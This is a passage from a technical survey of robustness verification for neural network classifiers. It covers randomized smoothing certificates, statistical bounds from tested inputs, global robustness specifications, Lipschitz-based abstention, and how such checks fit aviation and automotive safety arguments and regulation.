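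The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be any size. But it gives no guarantee for f itself, which may still be fragile at x0. The guarantee is also naturally in the ℓ2 norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and at that dimension the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.16 has a radius of only 0.003.

### Why the certificate has a confidence level

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, because p is a fixed number for each input. But nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then run f on 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound exceeds one half, they put it into the radius formula.

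With an error allowance of α = 0.001, unlucky sampling produces a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time. If the estimate of p is not too high, the guarantee covers every point within the radius, so the 0.1% is not a share of the ball where the guarantee may fail.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, proving p ≥ 0.99 at this confidence takes 688 copies. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ.

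*LipNeXt* argues that false certificates make smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that reducing them would take many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. When all 100,000 noisy copies agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Deterministic verifiers also occasionally produce false proofs because of bugs and rounding, and nobody can state their error rate in advance.

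In practice, a deployed system only approximates g by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and it abstains if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could push an input to where the vote is nearly tied, making the system abstain often even within the certified radius. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, their system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

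### Results up to 2026

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to classify. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level σ depend on the input. One smoothed model chooses σ, and another classifies with it. The proof requires σ to stay constant near the input x0, so the method also certifies the choice of σ and reports the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate gets half of the error allowance. The researchers also formalised their proofs in Lean.

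The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet as a percentage. The rows with a fixed σ use a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues, which removes most of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
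| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per input | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 9% to 17% at the three smaller radii over an earlier method that also varies σ, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their method at all three. With the 10,000 noisy copies they used, the certified radius is limited to about 3.2σ, or 1.6, so the fixed σ's certified accuracy drops to 0 at radius 2.0. Their method is useful mainly when one model has to cover both small and large radii.

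Certification is still slow. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image on a graphics processor took 14 seconds with a fixed σ and 23 seconds with the paper's method.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a network-attack detector, using only 200 noisy copies per certificate. The detector's accuracy under attack was up to 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that the confidence bound is conservative. The bound probably is conservative with so few copies, but the gap is weak evidence for this because the accuracy under attack excludes inputs the detector misclassified before the attack, and the researchers designed the attacks against a different model.

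## Do results at tested inputs say anything about new inputs?

Every guarantee so far, including the radius around a smoothed prediction, concerns one input and its surroundings. A set of these guarantees covers only the union of the balls around the tested inputs. Katz and colleagues list this among the main drawbacks of local robustness, because robustness at the tested inputs need not carry over to inputs that nobody checked.

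### How much the balls cover

Suppose a verifier proves robustness around all 60,000 MNIST training images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The region covered around each image is a cube with sides of 0.2, so it fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the 784-dimensional unit cube of possible images. All 60,000 regions together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of it. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) object to local specifications because such specifications leave out any input that isn't close to a known one.

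But volume is the wrong measure, because almost every point in that cube looks like television static, which no scanner will ever produce. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells and note that only a small share contain physically plausible images. A fairer measure would be how many of the images the model will actually receive fall inside a ball.

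A result at a tested input applies only to a small ball around that input, which probably contains almost no new inputs. The distances Geng and colleagues reported between MNIST images show that a ball of radius 0.05 around one person's handwritten 7 doesn't reach another person's.

The proofs therefore can't cover new inputs, but the tested inputs can still serve as a sample of them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that the "relevant" balls, which one would ideally check, have no formal definition, so people usually check the balls around a test set instead.

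### Tested inputs as a sample

An input fails if the model misclassifies it or if its ball contains a counterexample. If a share p of all inputs fail, n independent test inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this probability is 0.0495. So if 299 independent test inputs all pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of new inputs from the same source would fail.

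The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. But bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes 2,995 tested inputs with no failures. If five of the 299 inputs fail, the bound rises from 1% to about 3.5%.

The result still covers the worst case within each ball, and only the choice of the next input is random. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, call the probability of a failure in the next input's ball the adversarial risk. They bound it from the training data alone for support vector regression and related methods. Their training procedure uses only a few sample points from each region of possible changes, but the bound covers the whole region.

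One can also fix the acceptable failure rate and estimate the radius. Kielhöfer and colleagues define the robustness margin as the radius within which predictions stay the same for all but a share σ of correctly classified inputs. With σ = 1%, the smallest critical radius among 299 test inputs is a lower bound on this margin, again with 95% confidence. In their experiments, this kind of estimate, which assumes nothing about how the critical radii are distributed, needed about 200 inputs to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust. An estimate that assumes the radii are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) needed about 100.

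The saving depends on the log-normal assumption. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that a log-normal distribution fitted 11 of 12 ordinary MNIST networks but few of the adversarially trained ones. The slower estimate is therefore safer for networks trained for robustness, which are often the ones people most want to check.

### What breaks the inference

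The tested inputs must be independent draws from the same source as the new ones. If a car's test photographs all come from summer, the 1% bound doesn't apply in winter. If they are 300 consecutive video frames showing ten seconds of one street, they provide little more information than a single draw. Campi and colleagues give results for a source that changes between training and use, such as from a simulator to the real environment.

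Training inputs aren't a fair sample either, because training adjusts the weights to fit them. But Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the critical radii of training and test images for their 12 MNIST networks. That is reassuring about those networks, though the statistical test could have missed a small difference.

The guarantee covers an attacker who alters a randomly drawn photograph by up to ε, but not one who also chooses the photograph. If 0.5% of photographs are fragile, the second attacker can look for one of those and succeed every time.

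A verifier tends to time out on inputs near a decision boundary, so counting timeouts as passes, or dropping them, hides the inputs most likely to fail. The safe choice is to count them as failures. If ten of the 299 inputs time out and the rest pass, the bound becomes 5.6% instead of 1%. For CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

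### Weighting results by use

A test set may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Reliability engineers handle this with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose that a sign classifier has these (invented) failure rates:

| Conditions | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
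| Night | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

The overall failure rate is 0.38%, and fog accounts for more than half of it. On a coast where fog makes up 10% of use and daylight 81%, the same classifier fails 2.2% of the time.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to thousands of small cells. The probability that the model misclassifies the next input is

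λ = the sum over all cells of (probability that the input falls in the cell) × (share of the cell that the model misclassifies).

Their main example is a challenge dataset from Siemens Mobility in which each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two known points with different labels, here 0.004013, and cut the square into cells slightly narrower than that. A width of 0.004 gives 250 × 250 cells.
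2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by placing a small hill of probability on every known point and adding up the hills.
3. Give each cell a true label, draw random points in it, and count how many the model gets wrong. If a cell contains known points with different labels, count all of it as wrong.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

The sampling in step 3 tests random perturbations within a cell, not the worst one. If the verifier proves that the model is correct throughout a cell, the failure share there is zero and sampling is unnecessary.

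| Dataset | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes, so weighting raises the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If that includes the test set, the test error rate in the first column already estimates λ. It is higher than the weighted figure in every case, which suggests that the method underestimates λ. The likely cause is step 3. Most cells contain no known points, and for these the method takes the model's own majority answer as the true label, so a cell where the model gives the same wrong answer throughout is counted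 as error-free. The gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse dataset and much smaller for the dense one, which fits this explanation.

The upper confidence bound for the Siemens data, 0.4899%, also looks too close to the estimate of 0.4891%. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the number in the variance column, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless that column contains standard deviations, the bound should be about 0.9%.

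The method also assumes that the true label is constant and inputs are evenly spread within each cell, and that errors in the separate estimates are independent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to justify.

Images need further compromises, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and check only a random selection of balls around real images. Their estimate is the weighted average of the failure shares in those balls. They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

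Their MNIST balls have a radius of 0.3, just under an estimated separation of 0.369 between classes. But in a study by Tramèr and colleagues, human judges accepted a new label for about a quarter of the images altered by hand by that amount, so the true label isn't constant in these balls.

Proofs at smaller radii hardly help with balls this large. A proof at radius 0.1 covers only (1/3)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁷⁴, of a ball of radius 0.3. If the rest counts as a possible failure, the bound on the failure share stays practically at 100%. (Both papers suggest setting the failure share to the proportion that the proof covers, which must be a slip for the proportion it leaves uncovered.)

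*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws inputs from a generative program, runs a computationally intensive estimate of local risk on some of them, and predicts the risk at the others from how the margin varies under random noise. Despite the title, the result is a statistical estimate, not a proof about all inputs, and its accuracy depends on how well the program's inputs match real ones.

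### Why one label specification can't hold everywhere

Global robustness drops the reference input x0 and compares every pair of nearby inputs. In its plain form, it requires that

for every x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x′).

If the input space is connected (all in one piece), only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the model labels one image 3 and another 5. Each pixel differs by at most 1 between the two images, so if we move from one to the other in ten equal steps along a straight line, each step changes each pixel by at most 0.1. If no step can change the label, both images must have the same label, which is a contradiction.

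A slightly longer argument covers connected spaces that may not contain the whole straight line between two inputs. Let R be the set of points reachable from the first input in finitely many steps of length at most ε. Every point within ε of R is also in R, so R is open. No point outside R is therefore within ε of R, so the set of points outside R is also open. A connected space can't be split into two non-empty open parts, so R is the whole space and the label never changes.

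The requirement can hold in a space made of separate pieces. For example, if one input is a yes-or-no answer, the label may depend on it, because no small step leads from yes to no. The label still can't depend on the continuous inputs, which rules out almost every useful classifier. The repairs below all allow the label to change somewhere.

### Limiting the change in confidence

Katz and colleagues limit how much the outputs can change instead of requiring the label to stay the same. For every two inputs in a region D that are at most ε apart, the confidence in each label must differ by less than δ. This applies the invariance specification around every input in D rather than around one fixed input. A model can satisfy it even if its prediction changes from one class to another within D, as long as the confidences change gradually.

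The earlier network with two inputs has a Lipschitz constant of 4 over the whole plane, so its score z differs by at most 0.4 between inputs 0.1 apart. It therefore passes with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. With such a proof, one run of the model is enough to check the top class's lead at a new input. If the lead is at least 2δ, no input within ε can have a different label.

Katz and colleagues verify the property by encoding two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The large region D also leaves far more of them unstable than a small ball does. In 2017 their program could handle several hundred units for local robustness but only a few dozen for global robustness.

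Boetius and Leue show how to use a general-purpose verifier instead. They build a larger network that takes an input and a shift, runs one copy of the original network on the input and another on the shifted input, and outputs δ minus the largest difference between the copies' outputs. The property holds if the larger network's output is never negative. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a specialised search for the same kind of property.

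### Ignoring unconfident predictions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, still compare labels, but only around inputs where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold κ. Every input within ε of such an input must have the same label. Labels may still change near a decision boundary, as long as the model's confidence there is no higher than κ.

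The two-input network meets this requirement at ε = 0.1 with κ = 0.6. Its label can change within that distance only if z is between −0.4 and 0.4, where its confidence is below 0.6. But the required κ depends on the scale of z. Multiplying z by 10 would raise it to about 0.98 without changing any label.

Athavale and colleagues checked four networks of up to 50 units that take tabular personal data as input. For the network that uses German credit records, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs at thresholds above 0.75. For the other three, which use data on income, law-school results and reoffending, they found proofs at all thresholds above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less.

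The proofs for confidence above 0.5 show less than they seem to. A two-class model always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the threshold excludes almost nothing and the requirement is nearly the same as having no threshold. The stepping argument then implies that varying the continuous inputs hardly ever changes the label from the income and law-school networks, which is why they pass.

If the threshold at which a model passes is too high for any valid input to reach, the property holds but applies to no predictions. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) checked for this and found it for the larger perturbations in one income task.

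The softmax approximation in the 2024 method also limits it to few classes. With the settings used, the bound on the approximation error is 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten. Athavale and colleagues followed up in 2026 with *Differential Zonotopes*. The paper says that existing global verifiers can handle only tens of neurons, while local ones can handle thousands, and reports that its new method outperforms the existing global ones.

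### Permission to abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a label ⊥, meaning "no answer", to the model's classes. Two inputs at most ε apart may not receive different class labels, but either may receive ⊥. This leaves a strip labelled ⊥ between each pair of classes.

To decide when to abstain, they compute an upper bound K_i on the Lipschitz constant of each logit over the whole input space. If class j has the highest logit, the model computes, for every rival i,

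rival's logit + (K_i + K_j)·ε.

The model answers only if the logit of class j is higher than all of these values. With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and every K_i equal to 2, the largest rival value is 1.4 at ε = 0.1, so the model answers. At ε = 0.3 it is 2.2, so the model abstains.

Every answer therefore comes with a proof that the original model's label stays the same within ε of the input. This also gives global robustness at distance 2ε. If two inputs that close together got different answers, the original model would have to give their midpoint both labels.

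The check takes almost no computation at a new input because the constants K_i are the same everywhere. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds. The check also works on an image that an attacker has already changed by up to ε. If that image passes, the original model gives it the same label as the unaltered image, which is within ε of it. The attacker can therefore make the system abstain but can't make it give a different answer.

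A model that always abstains meets the definition perfectly, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on the share of inputs that get a correct answer. For ℓ2 perturbations, Leino and colleagues report that this share is 62.8% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, and 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on TinyImageNet at a radius of 36/255. Without abstention, the CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of images correctly, and 69.2% under a gradient attack. The model may therefore have abstained on up to 10.8% of the images even though the network was correct and robust on them.

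*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021), which extends the method, notes that a loose Lipschitz bound makes a model abstain on more inputs than necessary. Even the exact Lipschitz constant can cause unnecessary abstention. With it, the two-input network would abstain at x0 for any radius of 0.25 or more, although the label holds up to 0.5. Training that penalizes abstention can greatly lower the bound, which was 15.8 for the CIFAR-10 network trained this way and over ten million for an ordinary one.

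The method only multiplies the layers' norms and does no search, so it works for networks far too large for the other two repairs. *LipNeXt*, which has up to two billion parameters, relies on a similar kind of bound.

But the product must actually be an upper bound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that earlier programs could certify predictions that weren't robust. One weak point is power iteration, which estimates the most a layer can stretch a vector by repeatedly applying the layer's matrix to a trial vector. The estimate approaches the largest stretch from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Power iteration can also miss the largest stretch altogether. If a matrix triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, starting from (0, 1) gives 1 instead of 3, however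 long the program runs. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the program itself meets its specification.

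## How are the checks used in safety analysis, and what do they leave out?

A safety analysis starts from a harm, such as a part breaking in flight, and works back to the change in a model's output that could lead to it. That change determines which specification to check, and the rest of the system determines how large δ and ε should be.

### From a hazard to a check

Suppose a network estimates how many flight hours a bearing has left. Mechanics read the estimate every 20 hours and replace the bearing if the estimate is 60 hours or less. (The numbers are invented.) An engineer could derive a check in five steps:

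1. Identify the harmful change. If the estimate is too high, a worn bearing stays in service. If it is too low, the airline replaces a good bearing, which only costs money. The check should therefore limit rises.
2. Choose δ. A bearing with more than 20 hours left is safe until the next reading, so an estimate just above 60 may be at most 40 hours too high. If the network overestimates by up to 25 hours on undisturbed inputs, 15 hours remain for the effect of perturbations.
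3. Choose ε. If the vibration sensor is accurate to within 2% and the temperature sensor to within 1 °C, the region is a box with those limits. If an attacker could take over the temperature signal, the box should include every temperature that the signal can report.
4. Verify. At each of a representative set of inputs x0, a verifier tries to prove that f(x) − f(x0) ≤ 15 for every x in the box.
5. Record every proof, counterexample and timeout, together with the weights, the region, the specification and the version of the verifier.

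If the check passes, the estimate exceeds the true remaining life by at most 25 + 15 = 40 hours, even with sensor errors, so an estimate above 60 hours means the bearing has more than 20 hours left.

The 25 hours is the weakest number in this argument because it comes from test data rather than a proof. The test readings also contain sensor errors. Two readings of the same bearing, each off by up to ε, can differ by up to 2ε, so a check around recorded readings should use 2ε as its limit.

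Suppose that 300 checks produce 285 proofs, nine counterexamples and six timeouts. The timeouts count as failures unless a longer run settles them, so the engineers have to address all 15 inputs without a proof in the safety argument. They could retrain the network and repeat all 300 checks, or show that the counterexamples combine readings that no real bearing produces. They could also replace bearings at 70 hours instead of 60. This raises δ to 25 hours and may turn some failures into passes, but the airline then discards bearings earlier.

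### Aircraft collision advisories

ACAS Xu is the collision-avoidance system behind the prototype aircraft networks in earlier sections. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network takes the state of the two aircraft as input and scores the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the dangerous changes are those that lower the score of a wrong advisory or raise the score of the right one.

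One hazard is that the network reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. One of the ten original properties rules this out, and *Reluplex* proved that property for all 42 networks it tested. The property covers a range of encounters, so it is a regional check rather than a local one. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 verification problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

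Katz and colleagues checked local invariance on networks of this family. These invented scores show how that can miss the hazard:

| Advisory | Score at x0 | Score after a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 3 | 4 |
| Clear of conflict | 8 | 7 |
| Strong right | 9 | 14 |

With a tolerance of 2, invariance fails because the score for "strong right" rises by 5, even though that rise only makes a right turn less likely and the advisory is still "strong left". A targeted check, which forbids one particular wrong answer, passes as long as "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. On its own, that check would also allow a switch to "strong right", which might steer the aircraft into the intruder, so the engineer has to list every unacceptable advisory for the encounter.

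*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, reports checks on a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction and is closer than 2,750 metres. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The slides also describe a safeguard for such faults. Conventional software predicts where each plan would lead and can switch from the network's plan to a backup planner's.

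### Remaining life of aircraft parts

The bearing example simplifies a real case. Collins Aerospace has trained convolutional networks that estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft, and three of them form a VNN-COMP benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list three types of property:

- Robustness: between 2 and 16 input values change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: input values shift in one direction, by 5% to 20%.
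- If-then rules: the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

A monotonicity check is one-sided. For example, an engineer might require that the estimated life never rises when a vibration reading gets worse. This check would catch a small rise that a symmetric tolerance of δ would allow.

The benchmark's description does not relate its perturbation sizes, 5% to 40%, to any sensor's accuracy. The range helps in comparing verifiers because it produces both easy and hard problems. But in a safety argument, a pass at 5% means little if the sensor can be off by 10%, and a failure at 40% may not matter if the sensor can never be off by that much.

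In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced requirements on the whole input space with local requirements at the points of the test set. They then combined a relaxation of the network, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left it to later work to determine how well the local properties substitute for the global ones, which is the problem of new inputs from the previous section.

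This work was part of Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In its summary of the April 2023 report, EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, but that scalability remains a problem. The estimates support maintenance on the ground, so a mechanic can still inspect the part before anyone relies on an estimate in flight.

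### A driver's reaction time

SAFESCAD, a project at the University of York, studied cars that share control with their drivers. One of its networks predicts whether the driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. Grese and Pasareanu draw on this work in *Verification of the learned model*, which offers guidance for engineers. They propose a targeted check that forbids the prediction for a "fast" input from changing to "slow" anywhere in the ball but allows it to change to "medium".

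Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "fast", 1.8 for "medium" and −1.0 for "slow", and a verifier proves only that none of them moves by more than 0.5. This bound is enough for the targeted check, because "slow" reaches at most −0.5 while "fast" stays at or above 1.5. The label specification remains unproven because "medium" might overtake "fast".

Grese and Pasareanu present "slow" as the worst-case prediction for a fast driver. Whether it is the worst mistake overall depends on how the car uses the prediction. If the prediction determines how much warning the driver gets before the car hands over control, labelling a slow driver "fast" seems more dangerous, because the driver gets too little time. Labelling a fast driver "slow" would only make the warning longer. That mistake would matter more if the car stopped in traffic whenever the model predicted a slow reaction. The checks for the two mistakes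 take the same form, so the choice between them has to come from the hazard analysis.

The guidance also covers checks that change one input value at a time, with separate limits for increases and decreases. A network might tolerate a reading that is 10% too low but only 2% too high, and a check using a symmetric ball would give only the 2% figure. Engineers can use the separate limits to see which sensor needs to be more accurate, and in which direction. Grese and Pasareanu also suggest using the proven regions as guards, so that a safety controller can treat a prediction as more reliable when the input falls inside one. They give no numerical results.

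Engineers have begun to use similar checks in space systems. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) use Marabou to measure how far the inputs of a satellite's fault-detection networks can change before the output becomes unstable. The direction of the output change matters there too, because a missed fault and a false alarm have different consequences.

### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to prove something useful even about a controller with only 11 hidden units. Their one-sided rules require the drone to pitch down when it is more than a distance y* above its intended path, and to pitch up when it is more than y* below. They looked for the smallest y* at which Marabou could prove each rule for all inputs within the range of the training data.

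For the pitch-down rule, that distance was 46 for a controller with ordinary training and between 27 and 30 for controllers trained for robustness or for the rules. For the pitch-up rule, it was 42 for every controller. Horizontal positions in the data range only from 0.48 to 41.7, and Kessler and colleagues call such wide limits useless in practice.

The guarantee at y* = 46 may hold only because no input meets the rule's condition. The height above the path is the sum of the horizontal and vertical positions. If the training flights started no higher than 4.29, the highest start in the paper's later simulation of the whole flight, this sum can't exceed 41.7 + 4.29 = 45.99, which is below 46.

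The local checks used the loosened tolerance discussed earlier. With ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, the ordinary controller passed at 17.0% of training points and the robustly trained one at 23.9%. With ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, the robustly trained one passed at 92.5%, while Marabou timed out on the ordinary one before verifying 100 points. Verification can therefore fail to produce an answer even for a small network.

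### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the systems' lifetime. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, and the article mentions adversarial examples by name. A local robustness check is one way to support a claim of compliance, but the article sets no norm, radius or tolerance and doesn't require a proof. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

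ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard from 2023, covers formal proofs of robustness for neural networks. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods but does not specify how robust a product must be.

In aviation, EASA's concept paper on machine learning is guidance. The ForMuLA report links formal methods to objectives in that paper but recommends no specific method or tool. MLEAP, a follow-up research project, studied data quality, generalisation and robustness. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu among the project's three test cases. EASA expects MLEAP's final report to support its rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on a first proposal from that task, NPA 2025-07.

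ARP6983/ED-324 comes from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry. "ARP" stands for aerospace recommended practice, so the document binds a company only if a regulator, a contract or the company itself adopts it. Cofer's 2023 slides outline a draft, then called AS6983. After training a model, developers would have to show that it has no unintended behaviour, with evidence on three points:

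- Generalisation: how the model responds to new inputs within its intended operating conditions.
- Stability: whether small changes around the training points cause large changes in the output.
- Robustness: how the model responds near the boundary of its intended operating conditions.

In this vocabulary, a local robustness proof is evidence of stability, so a developer who submits one under the heading "robustness" may leave the actual robustness requirement unmet. The outline also calls for a robustness check on the target hardware, where rounding can invalidate a proof about the original network.

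In 2023, Cofer argued that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify even for the most critical functions, with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing as evidence. For minor functions, ordinary tests of the finished software might be enough. He did not expect complex networks, such as those for vision, to meet the objectives for critical functions yet. The image benchmarks that verifiers left unsettled in 2026 suggest that vision is still the harder case.

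### Robust but wrong

A constant model is robust at every radius, however inaccurate it is. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example for randomised smoothing. Their classifier has learned nothing and returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every input still gets a certificate, and the smoothing formula gives a radius that can approach 0.67σ.

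Evaluators usually respond by also reporting accuracy or certified accuracy. This exposes a useless model before deployment if the test set resembles the inputs the model will receive.

When nobody knows the right answer for a new input, a robustness proof shows only that the prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be just as stable as a right one. Stability can even make a mistake worse. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, noise may correct a fragile mistake in the next frame, but a wrong label that holds throughout the ball of nearby inputs is likely to persist until the scene changes. Repeated measurements from the same camera are then a poor safeguard, and a second kind of sensor is better.

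A correct prediction at x0 doesn't settle everything either, since the true label may change inside the ball.

### Attackers who leave the ball

A proof covers an attacker only if the attacker's options lie inside the ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that they seldom do. They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

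| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| People can't tell the input from the original | No convincing example found |
| The content stays the same | An illegal stream of a boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| The input looks innocent | A disguise that gets a banned person past both face recognition and guards |
| The input delivers a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
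| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In most of these cases, the attacker has no reason to start from a given input and stay close to it. Someone who streams a match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes nearly every pixel by more than any usual ε. A spammer can design a new image from scratch.

Even the familiar example of a stop sign doesn't fit attacks limited to imperceptible changes well. An attacker who wants a car to miss the sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Signs also fall over in storms, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that robustness to imperceptible changes is worth more mistakes on ordinary signs.

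Their criticism applies to research that claims to improve security, not to checks for sensor noise, where there is no attacker. Counterexamples also remain relevant. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a failure inside the ball matters if the attacker can produce that input. A pass is much less informative because it leaves all larger changes unchecked.

A region other than a ball can sometimes better match what an attacker can change. If an attacker can control one sensor completely but not the others, the region should include that sensor's full range of values. If the attack is a sticker on a known part of an image, the region should include every possible colour of those pixels and leave the rest unchanged. Such regions are often harder to verify because they include much larger changes. When no region covers the realistic attacks, the remaining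 protection has to come from elsewhere in the system, such as a map of where stop signs should be.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue, in the words of their paper's title, that certified robustness "Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security". They point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. This is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it, only if the certified input is genuine and correctly classified. An input that an attacker has altered can also receive a certificate, so having one doesn't show whether an attack has taken place.

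A certificate can still show that an attack has not changed the model's answer. As with the abstaining models of Leino and colleagues, it does so when the altered input's certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's change. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified limit, but they stress that the prediction may have been wrong before the attack. The certificate's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether real attackers would stay within that limit.

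A certificate can also create a false impression because its guarantee depends on the norm. In d dimensions, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers all ℓq changes of size up to r when q is smaller than p, but only up to r·d^(1/q − 1/p) when q is larger. For example, an ℓ∞ proof at radius 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image rules out all ℓ2 attacks only up to a length of about 0.03.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the area within a published radius when searching for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This makes sense for a service that keeps its weights secret, but it helps little if the attacker has the weights and can compute the radius.

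Their broadest worry is that words such as "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other defences, so that certification becomes "security theater". They grant that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make a system completely secure, but think that overconfidence is likely to cancel the benefit. They base this on a comparison with privacy guarantees, where researchers have studied users' expectations, rather than on cases in which a robustness certificate made people careless. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown.

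They also consider the reply that the tools are still meant for specialists, who can be expected to know the limits, and answer that managers and customers will see the results too. A safety argument can reduce this problem by treating the certificate as evidence only that this network, with these weights, keeps this label for changes up to this radius in this norm. Claims about accuracy, the training data, access to the system and recovery from errors then need separate evidence.

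### Models inside a control loop

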